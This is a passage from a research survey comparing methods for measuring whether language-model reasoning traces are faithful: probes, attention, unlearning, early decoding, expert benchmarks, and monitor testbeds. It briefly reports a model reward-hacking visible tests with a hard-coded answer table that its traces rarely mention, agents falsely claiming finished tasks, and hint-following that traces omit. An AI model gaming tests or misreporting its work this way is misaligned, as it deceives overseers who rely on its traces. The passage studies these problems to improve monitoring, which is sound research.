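*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes probes trained to predict sentence importance as measured by resampling. A trained probe can score a trace from activations the model has already computed, whereas resampling needs hundreds of rollouts per prompt. The paper reports "reliable" accuracy and a reduction in inference compute of many orders of magnitude. That reduction doesn't account for the resampling needed to label the training data.

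The paper also argues that if activations predict the scores, the scores probably reflect something real in the model's computation. But the probe may simply be recognising the kind of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans score higher than calculations on average, and that probes can easily distinguish the two. Suppose plans average 0.5 and calculations 0.1. A probe that recognises plans will predict importance better than chance, even if it can't distinguish an important plan from a useless one. Comparing sentences of the same kind within one trace would rule this out.

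Such a probe also inherits the faults of its labels, including scores close to zero for steps that the model would simply redo.

### Faithfulness as information flow

The methods so far score steps. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, score whole traces by how information gets from the prompt P to the answer A. In a faithful trace, they argue, it should pass through the written reasoning C, with no shortcut straight from P to A. They require three things:

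- The trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- The trace is complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the trace is known.
- The trace is necessary if changing it would change the answer.

One measure of sufficiency is the entropy of the answer when a separate model reads only the trace. Like Yu and colleagues' Sufficiency of Reasoning score, it tests what a reader could infer from the trace, not whether the original model used it.

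They have two ways to measure the other properties. One blocks attention from the answer to part of the text and measures how far the probabilities of the answer move:

- Shortcut = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))
- Necessity = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is KL divergence. The first formula hides the prompt from the answer, and the second hides the trace. The other way uses gradients. Let gₜ be how strongly the model's loss on the answer responds to a slight change in token t. The prompt's share of the total gₜ measures the shortcut, and the trace's share measures necessity. If gₜ sums to 2 over the prompt, 7 over the trace and 1 over the answer's own tokens, the shares are 0.2 and 0.7.

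To check these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four LLM judges found that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. But it scored lower on the attention-blocking measure of necessity, because hiding the trace changed its answers less than DeepSeek's.

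Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, but the problem may also lie partly in the comparison. Suppose a model writes "The professor says $11, so I'll go with $11." The model acknowledges the hint, but hiding the trace doesn't change its answer, because $11 is still in the prompt. A model can therefore acknowledge a hint's influence in a trace it doesn't need to reach the answer, and a good measure of necessity should give that trace a low score.

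The test is also too small to validate the measures that passed. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. A measure could also rank them correctly by picking up another difference between them, such as the length of their traces. Length is a particular concern for the gradient shares because they add up values over tokens, so a longer trace can get a larger share just by having more tokens.

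The same team also modified reinforcement learning, and in one of their methods only the trace's tokens contribute directly to weight updates. In a code-repair task, a model trained the ordinary way learned to pass the visible tests with a hard-coded table of answers, which it almost never mentioned in its traces. With the new method, the model cheated just as readily but mentioned the table much more often. This behaviour is better evidence than a change in the gradient scores, because it doesn't depend on those scores being valid.

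### Interventional step credit

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) return to changing the model's weights, adapting the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues. Tutek and colleagues asked the model for an answer without any trace, but Li and colleagues keep the earlier part of the trace because a step in a mathematical argument often depends on what came before it.

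To score S2 in the pens trace, they would proceed as follows:

1. Give the model the question and S1, and have it answer immediately.
2. Train a copy of the model to make S2 less probable at that point, while limiting changes to its other predictions.
3. Give the altered copy the same question and S1, and measure how its confidence in the answer from step 1 has changed.

If aₙ is the immediate answer before step n and hₙ is the text up to that point, the credit of step n is:

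- cₙ = |ℓ(aₙ | hₙ) before unlearning − ℓ(aₙ | hₙ) after unlearning|

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The credit is 1.0 whether ℓ falls from −0.2 to −1.2 or rises from −1.2 to −0.2, so a high credit doesn't mean that the step helps.

Neither version of the model receives S2 as input in this test. The credit measures whether the computation that leads the model to write S2 also supports the answer it is already likely to give. It can't show whether the written "16" helps the model later, which may be the step's main purpose in a long calculation.

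Li and colleagues deleted growing shares of the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces, always hiding the step that stated the final answer. Accuracy stayed higher when they ranked steps by credit than by attention or entropy, especially after many deletions. Unlearning high-credit steps harmed answers on 25 unrelated problems no more than unlearning low-credit steps did, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the scores.

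Every step needs its own training run, so the method takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran it on 1,000 traces for each of two models and then trained a separate 4-billion-parameter language model to predict from the text whether a step has high credit. They used these predictions to train the two models to write shorter traces. The table gives their reported averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

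| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Reward for short correct answers | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| The same, with attention scores for steps | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| The same, with interventional credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Rewarding short correct answers produces nearly all of the accuracy gain, even without step scores. The step scores mainly shorten traces. For the smaller model, using the attention scores of Nie and colleagues cuts slightly more text than using interventional credit, and it requires no unlearning.

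### Decoding the answer early

A model's internals can also show when it has settled on its answer. In the pens problem, this could help distinguish the model that recalls the answer from the one that needs the written steps. A good probe should be able to read $4 from the recalling model's activations before S1, but not from the other model's. If the answer becomes readable only after S2, the steps up to that point may well have produced it.

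In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked models' scores for possible answers at the end of each reasoning step. Across several model families, they usually found a sharp change from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the end of the trace. Probes on the activations predicted which stage a step belonged to, even on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Stopping the trace at the change to a stable answer shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

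Nikankin and colleagues similarly found, while preparing their data, that the models could answer after an average of 34% to 64% of their steps on HARP. The researchers also cite *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) among studies that describe many steps as "performative", with minimal effect on the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal because they leave the probability of the answer unchanged. The term fairly describes a particular trace, but those steps aren't pointless if some are checks that could have exposed a mistake, as they may be. Stopping early saves the most where such checks seldom find anything.

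Early decoding doesn't show that the steps before the boundary are unfaithful either. A model that has just calculated the total of $16 may have the change, $4, in its activations before it writes S4. S4 then reports a result that the model computed slightly earlier from S2. A trace is suspicious when it presents the answer as undecided long after the answer can be decoded from the activations.

### Wrong steps and attribution graphs

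*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a model's internals to look for logically invalid reasoning steps. For each step, it builds an attribution graph, which maps the active internal features and how strongly each one contributes to the others and to the output. A classifier then learns to separate correct from incorrect steps by the shape of their graphs. If the method works, the graph of a failed multiplication such as "4 × $4 = $18" will differ from that of a successful one.

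The patterns depended strongly on the kind of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic may do poorly on logic. The researchers also corrected some wrong steps by changing individual features identified using the graphs, which is better evidence than classification alone that those features contributed to the errors. However, a correctly executed step can still be the wrong step to take. If the model multiplies correctly when it should have added, the graph of the multiplication won't show the mistake.

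### From readable to used

Activations hold a great deal of information that has no effect on the output, so a probe's ability to read something from them does not show that the model uses it. For example, a probe might be able to read from S2 how many letters the word "packs" has, but that would not show that the model used that number to work out the change.

Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe on a model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about reasoning, and the probe still did better than chance. Random weights preserve some information about the input, and a trained probe can use it. Probes on trained models did better, so training adds information, but that information may not affect what the model writes.

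A powerful probe can also compute a property that the model never computed. This is less of a worry here because a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, reached 75% to 80% on HARP. So most of what the larger probe detected was easy to read from the activations.

To test whether the model uses the signal a probe reads, researchers would have to alter that signal and change as little else in the activations as possible. If a probe classifies S2 as important, for example, they could alter the activations so that it classifies S2 as removable, then check whether later steps stop relying on the $16. If nothing changes, the model probably wasn't using that signal, though it might have a second copy elsewhere. If the output changes, they would also need a control with random alterations of the same size.

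Nikankin and colleagues don't report such a test. They tried to interpret the weights of a linear probe by translating them into words, but got nothing meaningful. Scalena and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning early, which shows that its predictions are useful, but not that the model uses the same signal to decide when to stop. Bogdan and colleagues did intervene on the model, by disabling the receiver heads. Their result shows that the heads matter for accuracy, but not that they matter because they find important sentences.

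Researchers need to settle this to know whether a trace is faithful, but not to shorten it, because accurate predictions are enough for that.

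## How the measures compare on cost, reliability and validity

Causal tests of faithfulness range from taking almost no computing time to taking a great deal. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed five of these tests and a related measure, CC-SHAP, on one A100 GPU. The last column scales their average times to 1,000 traces.

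| Measure | What it runs | Time per trace | 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | One call to the tested model | 0.042 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Truncation | One call to the tested model | 0.043 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Inserted mistake | One call to a helper model, one to the tested model | 3.88 seconds | 65 minutes |
| Paraphrase | One call to a helper model, one to the tested model | 5.42 seconds | 90 minutes |
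| CC-SHAP | The contribution of every input token, to the answer and to the trace | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Unlearning | Separate training for every step, then one call per step | 20 minutes | 14 days |

Truncation and filler are quick because the tested model only reads an altered trace and gives an answer. Inserting a mistake or paraphrasing is slower because a helper model first has to write the altered text one token at a time, which takes much longer than reading.

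The tested models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions with short traces. The researchers truncated each trace only once, by removing a third of it. At the same speed, cutting a 144-sentence trace after every sentence would take at least six seconds. Unlearning slows down much more on long traces. If the 20 minutes covered five steps, a 144-step trace would take almost ten hours.

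### What CC-SHAP compares

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) introduces CC-SHAP, which tests whether the same parts of the input drive both the answer and the trace. It uses Shapley values, which measure each input token's average contribution to the output across many combinations of the other tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer and those to the trace. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful trace.

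One version of the pens problem includes a hint that a professor believes the change is $11. If the hint gets 0.9 of the credit for the answer but 0.1 of the credit for the trace, and the rest of the question gets the remainder each time, the score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. That low score is right if the model copied $11 and made up the steps.

But the hint may also have shaped the steps, for example by leading the model to misread the price. The two sets of credits would then be similar and the score close to 1, even though the trace never mentions the professor. CC-SHAP can therefore miss the omission that the hint test is designed to detect.

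### The methods side by side

The next table combines these times with figures from the earlier sections. The studies used different hardware and traces of different lengths, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Cost per trace | Access needed | Reliability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | About 30 minutes and $6 for three annotators | Text | High for clear errors, lower for where the first error is | Logical validity, groundedness |
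| LLM judge | One call, or one per step | Text | Varies with the judge and the prompt | Logical validity, coherence, or mention of a hint |
| PRM | One pass | Text | Repeatable, but verdicts depend on the threshold | Logical validity or utility, depending on its training labels |
| Hint test | Two runs and a classifier | Prompt and trace | Classifiers disagree | Whether the trace mentions a known cause |
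| Truncation, filler | 0.04 seconds | A model that continues from an altered trace | Repeatable if the model gives its most likely answer | Causal importance of the removed text |
| Inserted mistake, paraphrase | 4 to 5 seconds | A model that continues from an altered trace | Varies with the edit | Response to a false step or new wording |
| Resampling | Up to 7,200 times the length of a 144-sentence trace | A model that continues from a partial trace | Standard error of about 5 points with 100 rollouts | Causal importance, or utility with an answer key |
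| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes | Token probabilities | Not reported | Overlap between the inputs behind the trace and the answer |
| Unlearning | 20 minutes | Weights | Also changes 1% to 5% of other answers | Whether a step's content supports the direct answer |
| Length, token probabilities | Almost none | Text, token probabilities | Repeatable, but sensitive to settings | Chance of a correct answer |
| Attention, gradients | One extra pass, or about 72 times the trace's length to block each sentence in turn | Weights | Partly consistent across problems | Influence of a step on other text |
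| Probes | One pass, after training | Activations | Repeatable, but often weaker on new tasks | Whatever their training labels record |

A measure that takes longer to run doesn't necessarily track faithfulness more closely. Truncation tests whether the written steps change the answer, and it takes a fraction of a second. Unlearning takes 20 minutes and never gives the model the written step.

Internal signals give the same score for the same trace every time, but this repeatability can mislead because changing a setting can reverse the conclusion. Changing the distance measure did this for the deep-thinking ratio.

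### Validating a measure without ground truth

Researchers can validate a measure of logical validity by comparing its results with those of experts or a proof checker. They cannot validate a measure of faithfulness this way, because they would need traces already known to be faithful, and to identify those they would need a measure they already trust. Sun and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard. They treat all six of their measures as proxies and do not claim to show that any of them is valid.

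Researchers have tried to get around this by creating the cause of an answer themselves, by asking experts, and by asking narrower questions than whether a trace is faithful, which they can answer with repeated runs.

### Editing the model

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), an earlier paper by Zaman and Srivastava, takes the first approach. According to Sun and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava use model editing, which changes specific knowledge in a model's weights, to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces. They then check whether each measure ranks the faithful trace higher.

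An invented example shows how an edit can supply the missing ground truth. Researchers edit one copy of a model so that it places Lisbon in Spain, and another copy so that it places Porto in Spain. Asked whether the two cities are in the same country, both copies answer no. Now take two traces:

- (A) Lisbon is in Spain and Porto is in Portugal, so no.
- (B) Lisbon is in Portugal and Porto is in Spain, so no.

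Trace A is faithful for the first copy and trace B for the second, so a good measure should rank the more faithful trace higher for each copy. A judge that reads only the text will give each trace the same score in both cases, so it can rank them correctly for at most one copy. The same problem arose with the two models that write the same pens trace, but here the researchers know what each model relied on.

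The labels can be wrong if an edit changes the fact in only some contexts or damages other knowledge, because neither trace may then match what the model used. One edited fact is also far simpler than a long calculation, so a measure could pass this test and still fail on the traces of reasoning models.

### Expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used expert judgements instead in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. They collected nearly 1,200 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

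Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or had little confidence, and finally checked each other's labels. The researchers discarded cases that remained unresolved. The final agreement was high (kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but it doesn't show how often the experts would agree when working alone, because they had already discussed their disagreements.

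About a third of the traces were labelled unfaithful. In 42% of these, the steps seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen. In the other 58%, the reasoning broke down, for example because the model skipped a step or contradicted itself.

The researchers then compared eleven ways to detect the unfaithful traces, including a random baseline. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful traces found. The table shows their published scores averaged over the four question sets, with each model and set weighted equally.

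| Method | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 24.6 |
| Perplexity | 37.0 | Not tested |
| Inserting a mistake | 52.1 | 37.6 |
| Early answering | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| Removing steps | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| Answer tracing (token probabilities) | 46.7 | Not tested |
| Information gain (token probabilities) | 37.7 | Not tested |
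| Judge that looks for wrong steps | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| Judge that looks for unfaithfulness | 72.2 | 52.3 |

One of the two judges scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Gemini on biology, where removing steps scored 66.7 and the better judge 42.5. Of the two methods based on token probabilities, information gain did slightly worse than guessing, but answer tracing did slightly better on average than early answering. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that these methods do worst is therefore not true of both.

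They suggest that stronger models write more plausible unfaithful traces, which makes detection harder. The scores fall for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but so does the score for random guessing. If a share p of the traces is unfaithful, flagging half of them at random gives an F1 of about p / (p + 0.5), which is 40% when a third are unfaithful and 25% when a sixth are. These values are close to the two averages in the table. The better judge's score fell by 20 points and the score for guessing by 15, so much of the fall could come from the smaller share of unfaithful traces rather than from more plausible writing.

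### Whether expert labels favour methods that read text

The LLM judges' lead is partly due to how the researchers made the labels. Nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts relied on visible signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. LLM judges use the same kind of sign, while causal tests measure something the labels don't record.

Suppose the model that recalls $4 writes the original pens trace. The experts see a smooth argument and label it faithful. In the early answering test, the model answers $4 without any of the steps, so the test flags the trace as unfaithful. The benchmark counts the judge's "faithful" label as correct and the causal test's flag as a mistake, although the flag is correct for this model.

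The experts' labels reflect more than bad logic, however. The judge that looks for wrong steps scored about 8 points lower on average than the one that looks for unfaithfulness, but it should have done at least as well if the labels only recorded bad logic. The experts also labelled 189 traces with wrong answers as faithful. Still, they called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may be less faithful when they answer wrongly, or a visible mistake may make a faithful trace look unfaithful.

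FaithCoT-Bench is good evidence that a judge can reproduce expert readings of a trace, but it does not fairly rank judges against causal tests as measures of faithfulness. A fair ranking would require testing the experts' labels on traces with a known cause, such as a planted hint or an edited fact.

### Nine tasks with labels from repeated runs

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests methods without relying on expert judgement, using nine tasks in which a method must infer something about a model's behaviour from its trace. Human reviewers and LLM monitors (models prompted to read the trace) often did no better than chance.

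Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe what appears to be the same testbed in more detail. In one task, the method uses the opening part of a trace to predict whether the model, Qwen3-32B, will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To label each case, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from that point and kept the case only if at least 45 ended soon or at least 45 went on much longer. Anyone with the model can repeat the procedure and should get nearly the same labels.

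Another task comes closer to testing faithfulness. A model answers a question after being told that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the method is used to classify a single trace by whether the model followed the professor or reached the answer independently. The professor is always right, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the hint. The researchers ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it. If the hint raised the share of answers matching the professor's by more than 25 percentage points, they labelled the matching traces as hint-following. If it raised the share by 2 points or less, they labelled traces that gave the usual answer as independent.

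These labels are more informative about questions than about single traces. Suppose a model chooses the right option in 40% of runs without the hint and 70% with it. More than half of the matching traces might have ended in the same answer without the hint. Ivanova and colleagues adjust the scores for this, but nobody can tell which individual traces the hint changed.

Each method's score is its accuracy on positive cases multiplied by its accuracy on negative ones. A coin flip gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a method that flags everything gets 0. Each method was also tested on a different kind of question from those used to train or tune it. On the professor task, a monitor without examples fell from 0.77 on familiar questions to 0.46 on new ones, and a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.65 to 0.40. A probe that combines activations from the whole trace did best on new questions,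 scoring 0.67, equivalent to about 82% accuracy on each class.

The gap between probes and monitors was even wider for predicting the end of a trace. On new data, every probe had an AUROC above 0.90, while the monitors did worse than chance. The monitors predicted that the trace would stop soon in at least 93% of the new cases, although this was true of only half. The researchers tried several prompts, but only with GPT-5.2 at medium effort, so a better prompt or a stronger model might improve the monitors' results.

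FaithCoT-Bench and the testbed seem to support opposite conclusions about how well reading works, partly because of how each was designed. FaithCoT-Bench's labels come from reading. The testbed deliberately includes tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly, so it can't show how often reading fails in general. It does show that traces and activations can contain usable information that readers miss.

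No single method was best on every task in the testbed. A combination of all the methods, chosen by their results on familiar data, beat the human baseline on six of seven tasks, though that baseline is easy to beat if people often scored near chance. Some labels may reflect a simpler property than the intended one. In a task about whether a user's stated preference swayed a model's answer, the model's uncertainty about the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 on new data. A method could therefore do well on that task by detecting uncertainty rather than the user's influence.

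### Whether the measures agree

Measures that all capture faithfulness should usually agree about the same trace. Parcalabescu and Frank compared several measures that alter the input or the trace, and found that they often labelled the same trace differently. According to Sun and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that these tests are better understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

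Sun and colleagues' own framework, FaithMATE, tests agreement through training. If two measures capture the same property, training a model to score higher on one should raise the other. The procedure is:

1. Sample 40 traces per question from a model.
2. Score them with one measure, and pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring trace.
3. Train the model to imitate the best trace, or to prefer the best trace to the worst.
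4. Measure the trained model's traces with all six measures.

They did this with three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on the classifier. They used CC-SHAP only for the final measurement because it is too slow to score thousands of training traces.

| Measure used in training | Measure that should rise | Rose in |
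|---|---|---|
| One of the four text-altering tests | The other three, science questions | 45 of 72 cases |
| One of the four text-altering tests | The other three, logic questions | 51 of 72 cases |
| One of the four text-altering tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 cases |
| Unlearning | Text-altering tests and CC-SHAP, science questions | 24 of 30 cases |
| Unlearning | Text-altering tests and CC-SHAP, logic questions | 23 of 25 cases |

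If the measures were unrelated, about 36 of the 72 cases would rise by chance. The four text-altering tests are therefore related, but not closely enough to replace one another. In 8 of 12 cases, training a model to respond more to inserted mistakes made its answers less stable when a helper model reworded the trace. The two goals conflict because a model scores well on the mistake test by reacting to a change in the trace, but scores well on the paraphrase test by ignoring one.

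The conflict between the measures grew when the researchers merged a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on filler. The truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved further from its ideal value of zero. If only the truncation score were reported, this would look like a large gain in faithfulness.

Unlearning transferred more consistently, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. But some of the shared gains may have arisen because the models became more confident in their answers. The text-altering tests measure how much probability the original answer loses after a change to the trace, and a more confident model has more probability to lose, even if it uses its trace no differently. Accuracy on the science questions rose in every setting, so confidence may well have risen too. Confidence is unlikely to explain all of the gains, however,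 because they still transferred when accuracy on the logic questions hardly changed on average.

Agreement between the measures wouldn't prove that they are valid, because several tests can share a fault. For example, truncating a trace and inserting a mistake into it can both miss a step that the model used but can easily recompute. When the measures disagree, a claim that a training method makes traces "more faithful" should name the measure used and be limited to what that measure shows.

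### Screening with a cheap signal first

Researchers can limit the cost of the slower tests by using a fast one to decide where to apply them. If a screen costs c₁ per trace and passes on a share f to a test that costs c₂, the average cost is:

- c₁ + f × c₂

At Sun and colleagues' speeds, truncating 1,000 traces and then running unlearning on the 50 most suspicious takes about 17 hours, compared with 14 days for unlearning on all 1,000.

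The screen can be very simple. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI agents that claim to have finished a task when the state of their software environment shows they haven't. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83 on one benchmark, while none of the LLM judges exceeded 0.65. For the same number of flags, the classifier found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge, and it took 1/3,300 of the time. Advani recommends using such classifiers for triage after calibrating them for each domain. Calibration matters because a similar classifier performed much worse on new questions in the professor task.

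Staging also works for parts of a trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an internal proxy for when a model settles on its answer. The proxy and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps across nine models. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the text still contained deliberation after the proxy indicated that the answer had settled. The proxy alone couldn't show whether this extra text affected the final answer. The researchers also cut or corrupted traces, and these causal tests indicated that much of the extra text had no effect.

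### Pruning and verifying in ThoughtFold

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, use attention as the cheap signal and rollouts as the test. They start with a trace that reached the correct answer and look for a shorter one that still works:

1. They cut the end off the trace and use a binary search to find the shortest opening from which the model still answers correctly.
2. They rank the remaining steps by how much attention the answer pays to each, and use another binary search to find how many of the top steps the model needs.
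3. They check each shortened trace with four rollouts, and accept it if at least three are correct.

For a 144-step trace, the first search needs about eight cuts instead of up to 144. After training on the results to skip redundant steps, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 56% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.4%. Training on correct answers without pruning raised accuracy to 66.3%, so the main gain is shorter output.

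An experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how much the attention ranking adds:

| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 9,932 | 77.1% |
| Cutting the end only | 6,628 | 78.7% |
| Cutting the end, then removing random steps | 6,511 | 77.9% |
| Cutting the end, then removing steps by attention | 5,874 | 79.0% |

Cutting the end of the trace accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction. Random removal adds almost nothing and lowers accuracy somewhat, so attention seems to help choose which inner steps to remove. The evidence for this low-compute ranking is stronger than what Nikankin and colleagues found for gradients, where random removal did nearly as well.

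Four rollouts are a fairly weak check. If the model answers correctly only half the time from a shortened trace, the chance that at least three of four rollouts succeed is 5/16, or 31%. The test also measures only whether the model can still reach the answer without the removed steps, so it would probably discard useful checks such as S3 in the pens trace. The method doesn't work on traces with wrong answers, which are often the ones researchers most want to understand.

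### Grading only the most confident traces

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use confidence to choose which traces a judge grades. They sample 16 traces per problem and calculate each trace's confidence as the average probability of the least probable 10% of its tokens. They pool all of a model's traces on a benchmark, keep the most confident tenth, and draw 50 of those. GPT-4o-mini rates these 50 from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the judge grades 50 of 8,000 traces.

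The score can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of the problems in MATH500, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100. Filtering can also show that a model's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. As the researchers narrowed the selection from the most confident half of Phi-4-Reasoning's traces to the most confident tenth, the judge's average rating fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the model's most confident traces reached the right answer.

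The judge is given only text, so its score doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense of what the model relied on. Its ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. It is also given the reference answer, which could influence its ratings of the steps. Human ratings came within one point of the judge's in 78% of cases, but on a five-point scale two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge and the human annotators broadly agreed.

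Pathak and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that deployed systems tend to act on confident outputs. If a system instead shows users the first trace it samples, the filtered score leaves out most of the traces they will read. The score also doesn't measure the quality of uncertain traces, where a model may be more likely to guess.

Any screen limits what the later test can find. If truncation catches only 70% of the unfaithful traces, a perfect second test will still miss the other 30%. Researchers can estimate this loss by running the slower test on a random sample of the traces that the screen passed over. In the example with 1,000 traces, they might test 50 of the 950 that truncation did not select, which would double the time from 17 hours to 34. If none of the 50 were unfaithful, the true share among the 950 could still be as high as about 6%, or 57 traces, at the 95% confidence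 level.
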